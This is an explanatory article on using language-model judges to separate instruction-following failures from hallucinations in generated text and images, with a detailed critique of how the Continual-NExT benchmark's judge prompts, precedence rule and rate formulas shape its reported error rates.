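# Using a language model as judge to separate instruction-following failures from hallucination in generated text and images

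## The two kinds of error and how a model grades them

Evaluators of generative AI often have one model grade another. The grading model, or judge, reads a request and the text or image the other model produced, then returns a score or a label. Evaluators who want to know what went wrong, as well as how good the output is, often use two labels. One is for output that failed to follow the instruction, and the other is for hallucination, which roughly means that the output contains unsupported material that nobody supplied.

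Suppose a user supplies a company's annual report and asks for a summary in three bullet points. One model writes five accurate bullets, which is an instruction-following failure. Another writes three bullets, but one gives a revenue figure that the report does not contain, which is a hallucination. A third writes five bullets and invents a figure. If the judge may give each answer only one label (single-label grading), a precedence rule must determine beforehand which of the third answer's faults to record. The choice of rule affects the published error rates. For a hundred answers with both faults, one rule gives an instruction-failure rate of 100% and a hallucination rate of zero, and the other gives the reverse. Letting the judge give every label that applies (multi-label grading) avoids this choice, but the two rates may then add up to more than the share of bad outputs.

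### Definitions

An instruction-following failure is an output that does not do what the instruction asked. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which sorts the failures of AI agents into ten types, calls this "instruction unfollowing" and defines it as any deviation from the instructions or specifications an agent received. *HAD* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, splits these failures into doing the wrong type of task and missing a requirement such as format, length, subject or tone. If the instruction asks for a three-bullet summary of an annual report, a summary with five bullets misses a requirement, while a French translation of the report is the wrong type of task.

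A hallucination is content that the reference does not support. The reference is whatever the judge compares the output with, which may be a document, an input image, a known answer, the prompt, or facts about the world. In this example, the reference is the annual report, and a bullet that the report supports is grounded in it. Failures that fit neither definition, such as three accurate bullets with garbled grammar, count as "other errors".

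These definitions overlap. A request to summarise a report arguably carries an unspoken instruction to add nothing to it, in which case an invented figure breaks that instruction too. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explicitly told their models not to include new information beyond the given passages, so every invention was also a missed instruction. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, list a missed instruction as one type of hallucination. The output alone doesn't determine which label is right, so the evaluator has to define the boundary between the two errors in the judge's prompt.

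### Supported by what?

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on summarising news. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used trained annotators to check five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles. Four of the summaries came from different systems and one from the article's journalist. Three annotators read each summary and were told to ignore its quality and mark only the words that the article did not support. They then classified those words as intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, one article named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a system's summary called him a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks. The journalist's own summary of the same article did this by placing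 the election in 2016, a year the article never mentions.

The year was correct, so researchers also need to distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts this distinction and notes that some earlier work treated the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions that were true and improved the summary, but few met that standard. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, most hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong.

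A chatbot that answers from memory has no supplied source, so the old definitions need adjusting. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use the model's training data as the reference in that case. They call a conflict with the input intrinsic and a conflict with the training data extrinsic, and they treat factuality as a separate problem. Their examples concern the Olympics. A model whose training data stop in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Games took place in Tokyo; after Paris 2024 this is false, but the model has not hallucinated, because the answer matches what it learned. In another example a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. That is true, and on their definition a hallucination. (It also ignores the words "according to the document", so a judge could just as well call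 it an instruction-following failure.)

Training data are hard to use as a reference because outside evaluators usually cannot search them. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

Usage has not settled since. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates hallucination from factuality in the same way, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence, which means checking the output against the world. If a model gives a correct revenue figure that is absent from the annual report, the figure is a hallucination when judged against the report but not an error when judged against the world. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the reference.

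### Why one error rate is not enough

A model might miss the requested format in 30 of 100 answers and invent something in 10 others. After retraining, it might miss the format in 10 and invent something in 30 others. The combined error rate would be 40% both times, but the retrained model would be much less safe for anyone who relies on its figures.

There are reasons to expect such shifts. In *Continual-NExT*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model that handles both text and images on six tasks in a row and study what it forgets. They attribute instruction-following failures to differences in meaning among the tasks' instructions, and hallucinations to new knowledge interfering with old. This explanation may be wrong, but if it is right, rewording the instructions would help with instruction-following failures and do little for hallucinations.

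Training experiments give firmer evidence. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, already fine-tuned to answer from supplied passages, and trained it further on general instruction data. Its instruction-following score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Its faithfulness on tasks that call for paraphrase, measured by a separate model that checks whether the passage implies the answer, fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Conversely, training the chat model Vicuna-7B to stick to supplied passages made it more faithful but cut its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of that loss. In a follow-up check, the score dropped 36.8% on a random sample and 22.0% among answers that had kept roughly their old length.

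Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found a similar trade-off among four error types, all of which they call hallucination. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on worked reasoning problems lowered its error rate in mathematics from 95.0% to 89.1%, but raised its instruction-following error rate from 35.3% to 61.9% and its factual error rate from 43.2% to 67.0%. An average over the four types would show only that the model got worse, and would hide that the training had partly achieved its purpose.

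Both experiments used small models of seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the trade-off may not carry over to large current models. The case for separate labels does not depend on that size. Bang and colleagues point out that teaching a model to decline when unsure prevents hallucinations without adding knowledge, while giving it documents to consult can improve its factual accuracy. Neither remedy teaches a model to follow an instruction such as a three-bullet limit.

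### From human labellers to model judges

Human raters labelled instruction-following failures and hallucination separately before models were used as judges. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who rated the quality of each output from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the correct instruction or task, whether it satisfied a constraint stated in the instruction, and whether it hallucinated. Because they answered each question separately, they could record several faults in one output. They would presumably mark the five bullets with an invented figure as following the task, breaking the constraint and containing a hallucination.

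Unlike the yes-or-no flags, ranking outputs against each other required the contractors to decide which fault was worse. For the final evaluations, they were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases.

Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text or answering questions from it, where the output should contain only information from the input. On these tasks InstructGPT hallucinated 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. These rates measure faithfulness to the input and don't measure how often either model was wrong about the world.

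Human labelling of this sort is slow and expensive. The older automatic alternative, counting the words an output shares with a reference answer, is cheap but barely detects these errors. Maynez and colleagues saw summaries with invented names score well on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the model judge as a way to combine the scale of an automatic metric with some of an expert's reading ability. It also warns that small changes to the prompt can change the verdict.

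### What the judge receives and returns

Gu and colleagues write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C). The judge model P generates the evaluation E from the material being judged, x, combined with a context C, which is usually a prompt template. To sort errors, an evaluator typically fills that template with five things.

1. The original instruction, with all its constraints. A judge that sees only "summarise the report" cannot know that five bullets are two too many.
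2. The output to grade.
3. The reference, here the annual report. Without it the judge can only fall back on its own memory, and a question about faithfulness quietly becomes one about factuality.
4. The definitions of the categories and, in single-label grading, the rule for outputs that fit more than one.
5. The form of the reply: a single word, a label from a fixed list, a score, or a label with a short reason.

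The judge generates its reply, a program extracts the label, and the evaluator divides the count for each label by the number of outputs. Each stage can involve decisions that readers of the final rate rarely see. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, the judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, receives the question, the correct answer, and the model's answer and written reasoning. The paper's analysis of how failures are distributed excludes outputs that fit none of its six categories, so the percentages describe only the outputs that could be classified.

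The same study splits the work into two passes. One pass decides whether a correct answer rests on sound reasoning, and the other diagnoses why a wrong answer is wrong. The study argues that a judge asked to do both at once may conflate them. The same concern applies to judging instruction-following failures and hallucinations. An evaluator can ask the judge to choose one label from a list or to answer two narrow questions. One question could be "Is the sentence supported by the article?", a template that Gu and colleagues reproduce, and the other could ask whether the output follows the instruction. Asking two questions repeats the InstructGPT arrangement, with a model in place of the contractors.

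### Checking a judge against people

To check whether a judge's labels are reliable, evaluators have people label a sample of the same outputs and treat the human labels as the standard. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 10 of the same 100 outputs as hallucinated, but only 5 outputs are on both lists.

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Human: hallucinated | 5 | 5 |
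| Human: not hallucinated | 5 | 85 |

The judge and the person give the same label to 90 of the 100 outputs, so raw agreement is 90%. That figure is misleadingly high, because a judge that never marked anything as hallucinated would also agree with the person on 90 outputs.

Precision is the share of the judge's hallucination labels that the person confirms, here 5 of 10. Recall is the share of the person's hallucination labels that the judge also assigns, again 5 of 10. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, and here it is 0.50. For the "not hallucinated" label, precision and recall are both 85 of 90, so F1 is about 0.94. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels, here about 0.72, and it gives the rare label as much weight as the common one. The judge that never assigns the "hallucinated" label gets an F1 of 0 for that label and about 0.95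 for the other, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

Cohen's kappa approaches the problem through chance. If the person and the judge each marked 10% of outputs at random, both would say "hallucinated" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of them and both would say "not hallucinated" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could be:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

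A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The judge that never marks a hallucination scores exactly 0.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) show how much this correction matters on real labels. They based the judges' prompts on the guidelines they gave to people, and had the judges mark answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Because of known theoretical problems with kappa, they used the closely related Scott's pi instead. Pi estimates chance agreement from the two labellers' pooled frequencies, and gives the same 0.44 in the example above. One judge, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59. Some judges with more than 90% raw agreement still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one.

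Conversely, the judge in the table gives a hallucination rate of 10%, the same as the human figure, even though half of its hallucination labels are wrong. Its false alarms and misses happen to cancel, but they may not on the next model it grades.

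## One judge prompt for text and images: Continual-NExT

Continual-NExT is a benchmark for unified multimodal models, which use one set of weights to answer questions about images and to generate images. Qiao and colleagues train such a model on six tasks in turn, then have a judge sort its failures into instruction-following failures, hallucinations and other errors. The judge uses the same three categories for text answers, generated images and edited images. If an output both fails to follow the instruction and contains a hallucination, it counts as an instruction-following failure.

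### Six tasks in a row

Researchers call the loss of old abilities through new training catastrophic forgetting. Unified models face an extra version of it, because training on one kind of output can damage the other. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, call this cross-modal forgetting. In their experiments a single round of fine-tuning left the model's other abilities essentially intact, but chained rounds did not. After the model had learned Welsh from text, training it on anime images raised its perplexity on unseen Welsh text from 9.6 to 4,634. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

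Qiao and colleagues start from SEED-X, a unified model built on a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. They freeze its language model and train small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA, along with the layers that connect the language model to the image components. The plain LoRA baseline uses one set of add-ons for everything. Their method, MAGE, keeps separate add-ons for understanding text, understanding images, producing text and producing images, and updates only those the current task uses.

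The table lists the tasks in training order, with each model's score right after it trained on the task and again after all six.

| Task | What the model must do | LoRA, right after | LoRA, at the end | MAGE, right after | MAGE, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Answer a question about a photo | 59.68 | 18.40 | 62.10 | 45.42 |
| ImageNet | Name the object in a photo | 65.19 | 61.01 | 68.35 | 68.02 |
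| Flickr30k | Generate an image from a caption | 31.18 | 30.60 | 31.26 | 31.44 |
| OCR-VQA | Answer a question about a book cover | 41.22 | 19.38 | 37.09 | 27.28 |
| RefCOCO | Give the coordinates of a described object | 66.60 | 32.70 | 68.74 | 34.10 |
| HQEdit | Edit an image as instructed | 91.27 | 91.27 | 91.19 | 91.19 |

Qiao and colleagues score the four text tasks by accuracy, comparing each answer with a stored label. They score the two image tasks by similarity, using a model called CLIP, so a score of 31 on Flickr30k does not mean that 31% of the images were right.

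The benchmark's forgetting figure is the average fall between the two columns over the first five tasks. HQEdit comes last, so the model has had no chance to forget it. Forgetting is 20.36 points for LoRA and 12.26 for MAGE. A third method, MoELoRA, which routes inputs among several sets of add-ons, comes out at 19.08. (The written formula measures the fall from the best score since training, which would give about 23.1 for LoRA. The published figures match the fall from the score right after training.)

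### Why sort the failures

When accuracy on VQAv2 falls from 59.68% to 18.40%, the model may have lost knowledge about photos, or it may have stopped answering in the requested form. The intermediate scores suggest that it kept much of the knowledge. LoRA's accuracy on VQAv2 had dropped to about 20% before training on OCR-VQA raised it to 50.26%. The OCR-VQA questions are about book covers, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model what is in the VQAv2 photos. Qiao and colleagues describe the recovery as knowledge transfer between similar tasks, but the scores would be the same if the model had resumed answering in the requested form.

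*CoIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already separated the two kinds of loss. It trained models on eight tasks in sequence, and Continual-NExT takes its text instructions from this benchmark. The models read images but write only text. One question shows a map of a colony, lists four names and asks for the letter of the right one. After training on later tasks, the model LLaVA answered "New Hampshire" where the label was "B". An exact comparison marks that as wrong, although New Hampshire was the right colony. Chen and colleagues therefore scored every output twice, once by exact comparison and once with a judge that ignored the form of the answer and graded its key information. LLaVA lost an average of 32.62 points by the first measure and 10.88 by the second, so Chen and colleagues concluded that most of the forgetting was a loss of instruction following.

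*Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) reports the same pattern in language models trained on a sequence of tasks. On general test questions, accuracy at following instructions fell by 10.24 points, while accuracy on the underlying knowledge rose by 1.93 points.

Qiao and colleagues replaced the pair of scores with one label per failure and extended the labels to images. They hoped the labels would show whether conflicting instructions or conflicting knowledge had caused each loss.

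### The three prompts

The judge is Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba that reads both text and images. It uses three prompts with the same layout. Each lists the material to judge, defines the three categories, and specifies the order of the checks and the format of the reply. The prompts share category names but define the categories differently.

| | Text answer | Generated image | Edited image |
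|---|---|---|---|
| The judge receives | Question, answer, label | Instruction, generated image | Source image, instruction, edited image |
| Instruction unfollowing | The answer misses the intent or constraints of the instruction in the question | The image misses the intent or constraints of the instruction | A required edit is missing or wrong, or a change contradicts the instruction |
| Hallucination | False or unsupported content that is not grounded in the label | False or unsupported content that is not grounded in the instruction | New elements, attributes or changes that the instruction neither requests nor implies |
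| Others | Any other error | Any other error | Any other error, including minor artifacts and unclear cases |

The text and image prompts add that hallucinated outputs typically meet the instruction's "syntactic or structural requirements" but depart from the facts.

In all three, the judge has to take the same steps:

1. Decide whether the output follows the instruction.
2. Decide whether it contains a hallucination.
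3. If it has both faults, classify it as instruction unfollowing.

The third step is the precedence rule. The judge then replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with one field for the error types and another for an explanation.

The template for this reply lists all three error types, although the rule never leaves more than one. A judge could therefore choose one label from the list or return several. The editing prompt also omits the brackets around the list, so its template isn't valid JSON. Qiao and colleagues do not explain what their program does with a reply that contains two labels. If it keeps only the first, the result would usually still be the instruction failure, because that label comes first in the template.

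The judge also has no label for a correct output, so someone has to pick out the failures before the judge sees them. This is simple for text, since an answer that doesn't match the reference answer has failed. For images, the CLIP score is a continuous number, and Qiao and colleagues give no threshold below which an image counts as a failure.

### Testing the definitions on text

One VQAv2 test question asks where a man is looking and requests a single word or phrase. The label is "down". If the model answers "up", the answer has the requested form but contradicts the label, so it is a hallucination. A paragraph of description would be an instruction-following failure whether it ended with "down" or "up", because under the rule an answer with both faults counts as an instruction-following failure.

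In practice, the text prompt mostly separates errors of form from errors of content, and its hallucination category is very wide. If the model calls a recreational vehicle a truck in the ImageNet task, this ordinary recognition error counts as a hallucination because the answer is well-formed but conflicts with the label. Hardly anything is left for the "others" category. One candidate is an example from Chen and colleagues' *CoIN*, where a model answers "Two apples" and the label is "Two". The answer fails an exact comparison, but it is true and is a phrase, as requested.

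The judge also has little to check an answer against. It can read images, but the text prompt does not include the photo. VQAv2 has ten human answers to each question because people describe the same picture differently, but the test item includes only one. If the man is looking at his phone and the model answers "at his phone", the judge can compare that only with the label "down" and may call a correct answer a hallucination.

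A deeper problem is that a single wrong answer on the RefCOCO task can fit both definitions. In one photo, the box around the hot dog without peppers has the coordinates [0.27, 0.42, 0.83, 0.73], and the box around the one with jalapeños has [0.14, 0.49, 0.69, 0.84]. If the instruction asks for the first and the model returns the second, the answer fits the definition of hallucination because the box disagrees with the label. It also fits the definition of instruction unfollowing because the model failed to locate the object described in the instruction. A judge that identifies both errors will apply the rule and record an instruction failure, but one that interprets the instruction as "return a box" will record a hallucination. The prompt does not specify which interpretation is right.

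The same ambiguity affects every question. Asking what position a baseball player is playing means asking for the correct position, so a wrong answer can also count as a failure to follow the instruction. The judge can separate the two categories only if it reads "instruction" narrowly, as the type of task and the form of the answer. The remark that hallucinated outputs typically have the right structure supports that reading, but the phrase "semantic intent" in the definition of instruction unfollowing supports a broader one.

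### Testing the definitions on images

For generated images, the judge has no label and checks for both instruction failures and hallucinations by comparing the image with the instruction. An instruction failure is something the instruction asked for that the image lacks, and a hallucination is something in the image that the instruction did not ask for.

One Flickr30k caption describes a woman in a black long-sleeved top and blue jeans who is kneading bread. An image without any bread has an omission, and an image with a second woman has an addition. If the jeans are red, the image has both, because the blue in the caption is missing and a red that isn't in the caption has appeared. The same is true of any such substitution, so under the precedence rule it counts as instruction unfollowing. For images, the rule therefore applies to simple substitutions as well as to outputs with two unrelated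 faults.

Additions are hard to define too. The caption doesn't mention a table, a wall or the woman's hair colour, though the image must show something in those places. Read literally, "not grounded in the given instruction" would apply to every image generated from a caption, so the judge has to decide which details the caption leaves open. The definition also includes "factually incorrect" content, which means checking the image against facts about the world as well as the caption. A third hand on the woman could therefore count as a hallucination even though the caption doesn't specify how many hands she has. In the editing task, the same hand might count as a minor artifact, and so as an "other" error.

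The editing prompt is the clearest of the three because the judge can compare the output with the source image. In one HQEdit example, the model is told to replace an antique desk with a modern one, swap a leather stool for a white chair and hang framed artwork on the walls. The judge can spot a required edit that is missing, such as when the stool is still there, and a change that nobody requested, such as a different floor colour.

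"Hallucination" therefore covers nearly any well-formed wrong answer in the text tasks but only additions to an otherwise compliant picture in the image tasks, so an average over both kinds of task measures two different things.

### The reported rates

Qiao and colleagues publish error types for three methods. Each figure is in percentage points, averaged over the first five tasks.

| Method | Instruction-following failure | Hallucination | Other | Sum |
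|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.07 | 11.11 | 0.18 | 20.36 |
| MoELoRA | 8.47 | 10.53 | 0.08 | 19.08 |
| MAGE | 4.42 | 7.48 | 0.36 | 12.26 |

Compared with LoRA, MAGE cuts instruction-following failures by about half and hallucinations by about a third. Hallucinations make up 55% of these errors for LoRA and 61% for MAGE, even though the rule counts every doubtful case as an instruction-following failure. This seems to contradict *CoIN*, where instruction following accounted for most of the loss. The models differ, but the different definitions could explain much of the gap. When LLaVA answered "Car" and the label was "Pickup", the judge in *CoIN* gave the answer 8 out of 10 for knowledge. Under the Continual-NExT definition, it would presumably count as a hallucination.

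The "other" category is too small to interpret. Qiao and colleagues suggest that it is larger for MAGE than for LoRA because some errors moved there from the other two categories. But the difference is 0.18 points, and LoRA's total forgetting has a standard deviation of 0.31 points over three training runs.

### What the rates count

Qiao and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

Avg.HAL = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [H(T,i) − (H(T,i) ∩ H(i,i))]

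where T is the number of tasks and the sum runs over every task i except the last. H(T,i) stands for the hallucinations on task i at the end of all training, and H(i,i) for those right after the model trained on task i. The formula counts outputs that are hallucinations at the end and were not hallucinations before. The other two rates have the same form.

Rates computed this way should normally add up to more than the fall in accuracy. Suppose a task has 100 test questions, and the model answers 60 correctly right after training. By the end, 25 of those 60 answers have gone wrong, 15 as hallucinations and 10 as instruction failures. Another 5 answers have gone from wrong to right, and 4 old instruction failures have turned into hallucinations. The formula gives 19 new hallucinations and 10 new instruction failures, 29 in all, but accuracy has fallen only 20 points, from 60% to 40%.

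In the published table, however, the three rates add up exactly to the forgetting figure for every method. With the formula as written, this could happen only if training never repaired an error or changed one type of error into another, which is hard to believe. LoRA's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 65.19% to 78.80% while the model was learning to generate images, so later training can repair errors. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), which measures losses and gains separately, found moderate amounts of both after instruction tuning. The most likely explanation is that Qiao and colleagues divided the net fall in accuracy in proportion to the judge's labels, although they describe no such step. The rates are therefore safer to read as shares of the net loss than as counts of new errors.

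On that reading, the published rates in effect describe short text answers, and images hardly affect them. LoRA's scores on the five tasks fall by a total of 101.78 points, of which 0.58 come from Flickr30k. MAGE's Flickr30k score rose slightly. HQEdit is the last task in the sequence and is left out of the average, so the editing prompt has no effect on the published rates. Qiao and colleagues also trained MAGE with the tasks in reverse and in alphabetical order, which would have brought HQEdit into the average, but they don't report error types for those runs.

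Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, offer a reason why the image score barely moved. They trained four unified models on a series of tasks and found that ordinary image generation was nearly unaffected, but the models lost much of their ability to draw particular subjects they had learned from a few photos each. After the models had learned 19 such subjects in a row, quality scores for the first one had dropped by 84% to 90%. A benchmark that included this skill would produce many more failures to sort with the image prompt.

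Hallucination's larger share for MAGE could also come from a change in which text tasks the model forgets, with no change in how it fails at any of them. RefCOCO, where the definitions fit worst, accounts for a third of LoRA's forgetting and more than half of MAGE's. Rates for each task would settle this, but Qiao and colleagues publish only the averages. They also publish no rates for the other methods they tested, including PGP, whose forgetting of 13.54 points is closest to MAGE's.

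### No check against human labels

Qiao and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's labels and human labels, and no second judge. They also don't say how many failures the judge labelled. LoRA's final accuracies imply about 13,400 wrong answers on the four text tasks, and people could have checked a few hundred of them with modest effort.

Other benchmarks for continual learning did compare their judges with humans, though on scores rather than error categories. *MLLM-CTBench* (2025) correlates its evaluator's scores with human annotations. For *CoIN*, Chen and colleagues asked AI researchers to grade a sample of outputs using the judge's instructions. The researchers' scores fell by 8.13 points during training and the judge's by 10.88, which Chen and colleagues took as confirmation that the judge was reliable. The scores agree less well on single tasks. On VizWiz, a set of questions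 asked by blind people about their photos, the researchers gave the freshly trained model 80 and the judge gave it 42.

Two studies of image generators tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model from the same family as the Continual-NExT judge. In *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), it sorted 2,400 outputs into three classes and agreed with expert annotators at a kappa of 0.81, the best of four candidate judges. Agreement was much weaker in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), where the model graded how far images still showed unwanted content on a four-class scale and matched the majority human label 62.2% of the time. Merging the "safe" and "partial" classes raised the match to 82.6%, so about 20 points of the disagreement was between those two classes.

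Evidently the same judge can be dependable with one set of categories and mediocre with another. Continual-NExT's definitions of instruction unfollowing and hallucination look similar enough that a judge would confuse the two. A larger judge might do better, but nobody has tested one on these prompts.

### What the precedence rule does to the rates

Even if a judge applied the definitions perfectly, its rates would still depend on the rule for classifying failures. For example, 100 failures might include 40 that only violate the instruction, 25 that only contain hallucinations, 25 that do both, and 10 that are other errors.

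| Rule | Instruction-following failure | Hallucination | Other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction failure wins | 65 | 25 | 10 | 100 |
| Hallucination wins | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Multi-label | 65 | 50 | 10 | 125 |

Instruction failures outnumber hallucinations by more than two to one under the first rule, which Continual-NExT uses, but hallucination is the bigger problem under the second.

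The effect on comparisons between methods is worse. Suppose a new training method fixes the instruction error in the 25 mixed cases and changes nothing else. Those outputs still contain hallucinations, so there are now 40 pure instruction failures, 50 pure hallucinations and 10 other errors. Under the Continual-NExT rule, the reported number of hallucinations doubles from 25 to 50, although the new method added none. A reader would conclude that the method reduces instruction failures but causes more hallucinations. If hallucination took precedence, the reported counts would stay at 40, 50 and 10 and would not show the improvement. Multi-label grading correctly shows instruction failures falling from 65 to 40 and hallucinations staying at 50.

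In general, with the instruction failure taking precedence,

change in reported hallucinations = change in outputs that contain a hallucination − change in mixed cases

In the example the first term is 0 and the second is −25, so the reported number rises by 25.

The written formula for Avg.HAL would make this worse. If an answer was wrong in both form and content right after training, but wrong only in content at the end, it has improved. The formula would still count it as a new hallucination and add it to the model's forgetting.

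The published rates limit how many hallucinations the rule could hide. LoRA's hallucination rate is 11.11 points, and any of its 9.07 points of instruction failures might also contain hallucinations, so its full rate lies between 11.11 and 20.18. MAGE's lies between 7.48 and 11.90. The ranges overlap slightly, so the labels alone cannot rule out a small rise in hallucinations under MAGE, but this is unlikely because it would require nearly all of MAGE's instruction failures to contain a hallucination and almost none of LoRA's. If the same proportion of instruction failures contain hallucinations for both methods, MAGE reduces hallucinations by between 3.63 points, the reported figure, and 8.28 points. The rule has therefore probably made MAGE look less effective against hallucination than it is.

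Something like the hypothetical repair has happened in practice. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, distinguish superficial forgetting, where the model answers in the wrong format, from essential forgetting, where the format is right but the content is wrong. They rewrote 20% of each task's training data into other answer formats to keep the model from getting stuck in one style. Average accuracy at the end of training rose from 41.59% to 47.88%. In their examples, the answers now had the requested form, but some were still wrong. Under the Continual-NExT rule, those wrong answers would move from the instruction column to the hallucination column.

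Image generators show a related pattern. In *VIF-Bench*, Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues (2026) tested models that take visual instructions, such as arrows and layout boxes drawn on an input image. They scored separately how well each output followed these instructions and whether the drawn marks leaked into it. Among the models that were better at following instructions, closer adherence tended to go with more leaked marks. A single label per image would obscure this trade-off, because the rule would record a leaked arrow only when the image followed every instruction.

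### The case for the rule

The rule does have practical advantages. Each failure gets exactly one label, so the shares add up to 100%, and a total such as LoRA's 20.36 points can be split into parts that don't overlap. Rates can't be added up this way when a failure can have several labels.

A better argument is that some outputs contain nothing to check for hallucination. In one example from *SEFE*, a model answers a multiple-choice question with the coordinates of a box. A judge can't tell from four numbers whether the model could still pick the right option. Chen and colleagues argue that format errors have to be dealt with first, because they can hide what the model has learned. Asking whether such an output is hallucinated isn't useful, and instruction failure is the only label that makes sense.

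That argument applies to outputs that do the wrong task, but it is much weaker when the model does the right task and misses one constraint. If the colony question requires a letter and the model writes "Vermont", the form is wrong, but a judge with the list of options can see that the content is wrong too. The same is true of a five-bullet summary with an invented revenue figure when the user asked for three bullets. The judge has already found both errors when it reaches the third step of the prompt, and the rule requires it to discard one.

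## Counting a missed instruction as a hallucination

Continual-NExT needs a precedence rule because it treats instruction-following failures and hallucinations as separate categories. Some researchers instead classify a missed instruction as a kind of hallucination. A judge that uses their definitions never has to choose between the two labels, but the hallucination rate then includes outputs in which the model invented nothing. Of the 100 hypothetical failures in the previous section, 25 would count as hallucinations under Continual-NExT's rule and 90 under the broader definition.

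### The instruction as part of the reference

Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two groups. Factuality hallucinations conflict with facts about the world or make claims that nobody can verify. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from what the user supplied or contradict other parts of the same output. These include "instruction inconsistency", where the output deviates from the user's instructions. Earlier definitions compared the output with a source document. Huang and colleagues also compare it with the instructions because following them is now central to how language models work.

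In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but it is a hallucination by their definition because the model answered the question instead of translating it. They exempt departures made for safety and count only unintentional ones. A judge given only the request and the output has to guess whether a departure was unintentional or made for safety.

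*HAD* builds on this scheme. Its 11 types of hallucination include the two instruction failures described earlier, doing the wrong type of task ("task type inconsistency") and missing a requirement ("task requirement inconsistency"). Leaving out details of a supplied text is a separate type, "information omission", in the branch that compares the output with that text. These types can overlap. If a user asks for the revenue and profit in an annual report and the model gives only the revenue, it has both missed a requirement and omitted information. *PRISM* also classifies instruction errors as hallucination.

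The *HAD* study also trained models to assign these labels. GPT-4o produced the faulty examples by altering correct answers to add a particular type of error, and two annotators checked each one in the test set. The 14-billion-parameter model chose the right label for 83% of 2,248 test outputs, half of which had no error. Because each faulty output was made to contain one type of error, the test shows little about outputs that fit two. A simpler version of the model decides only whether an output contains a hallucination, so it should label five accurate bullets the same way as an invented revenue figure.

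Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, a benchmark for hallucination detectors, places "instruction hallucination" beside factual and faithfulness hallucination. The examples include using the wrong format, ignoring a length limit and answering only part of a question. But the benchmark hardly measures any of this. Its 150 questions come from three question-answering datasets, and its overall score is

HalluScore = (1 − e)^0.4 × s^0.3 × (1 − f)^0.3

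where e is the share of claims that contradict known facts, s is how similar in meaning the answer's sentences are to each other, and f is the share of claims that have no source. An accurate answer in five bullets could score as well as one that kept to the requested three. The definition is broad, but the measurement is narrow.

### Intent hallucination

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) measures missed instructions. It uses the term "intent hallucination" for an answer that departs from the user's query, whether or not the answer is factually accurate. The model may ignore part of the query (omission) or respond to something the query did not contain (misinterpretation).

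Their formal definition contains the best argument for using the word "hallucination". Let C(q) be the set of constraints in a query q. An ideal answer y depends only on those constraints, while a faulty answer y_h depends on a different set, Ĉ(q), in which some constraint is missing or altered:

y ~ P(· | C(q)) and y_h ~ P(· | Ĉ(q))

On this account, the model has invented a query and answered it instead of the user's, though every statement in the answer may be true.

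However, Ĉ(q) cannot be observed, and some of the paper's own findings don't fit the account well. Models often wrote poems with the wrong number of words per line, which Hao and colleagues attribute to the way models split text into chunks before processing it. If so, a model may have registered the constraint but been unable to meet it. In another case, GPT-4o was asked to name explorers who were not born in England or Portugal, and it named Magellan while noting that he came from Portugal. Since the answer included the fact that ruled Magellan out, it's hard to argue that the model had lost track of the constraint.

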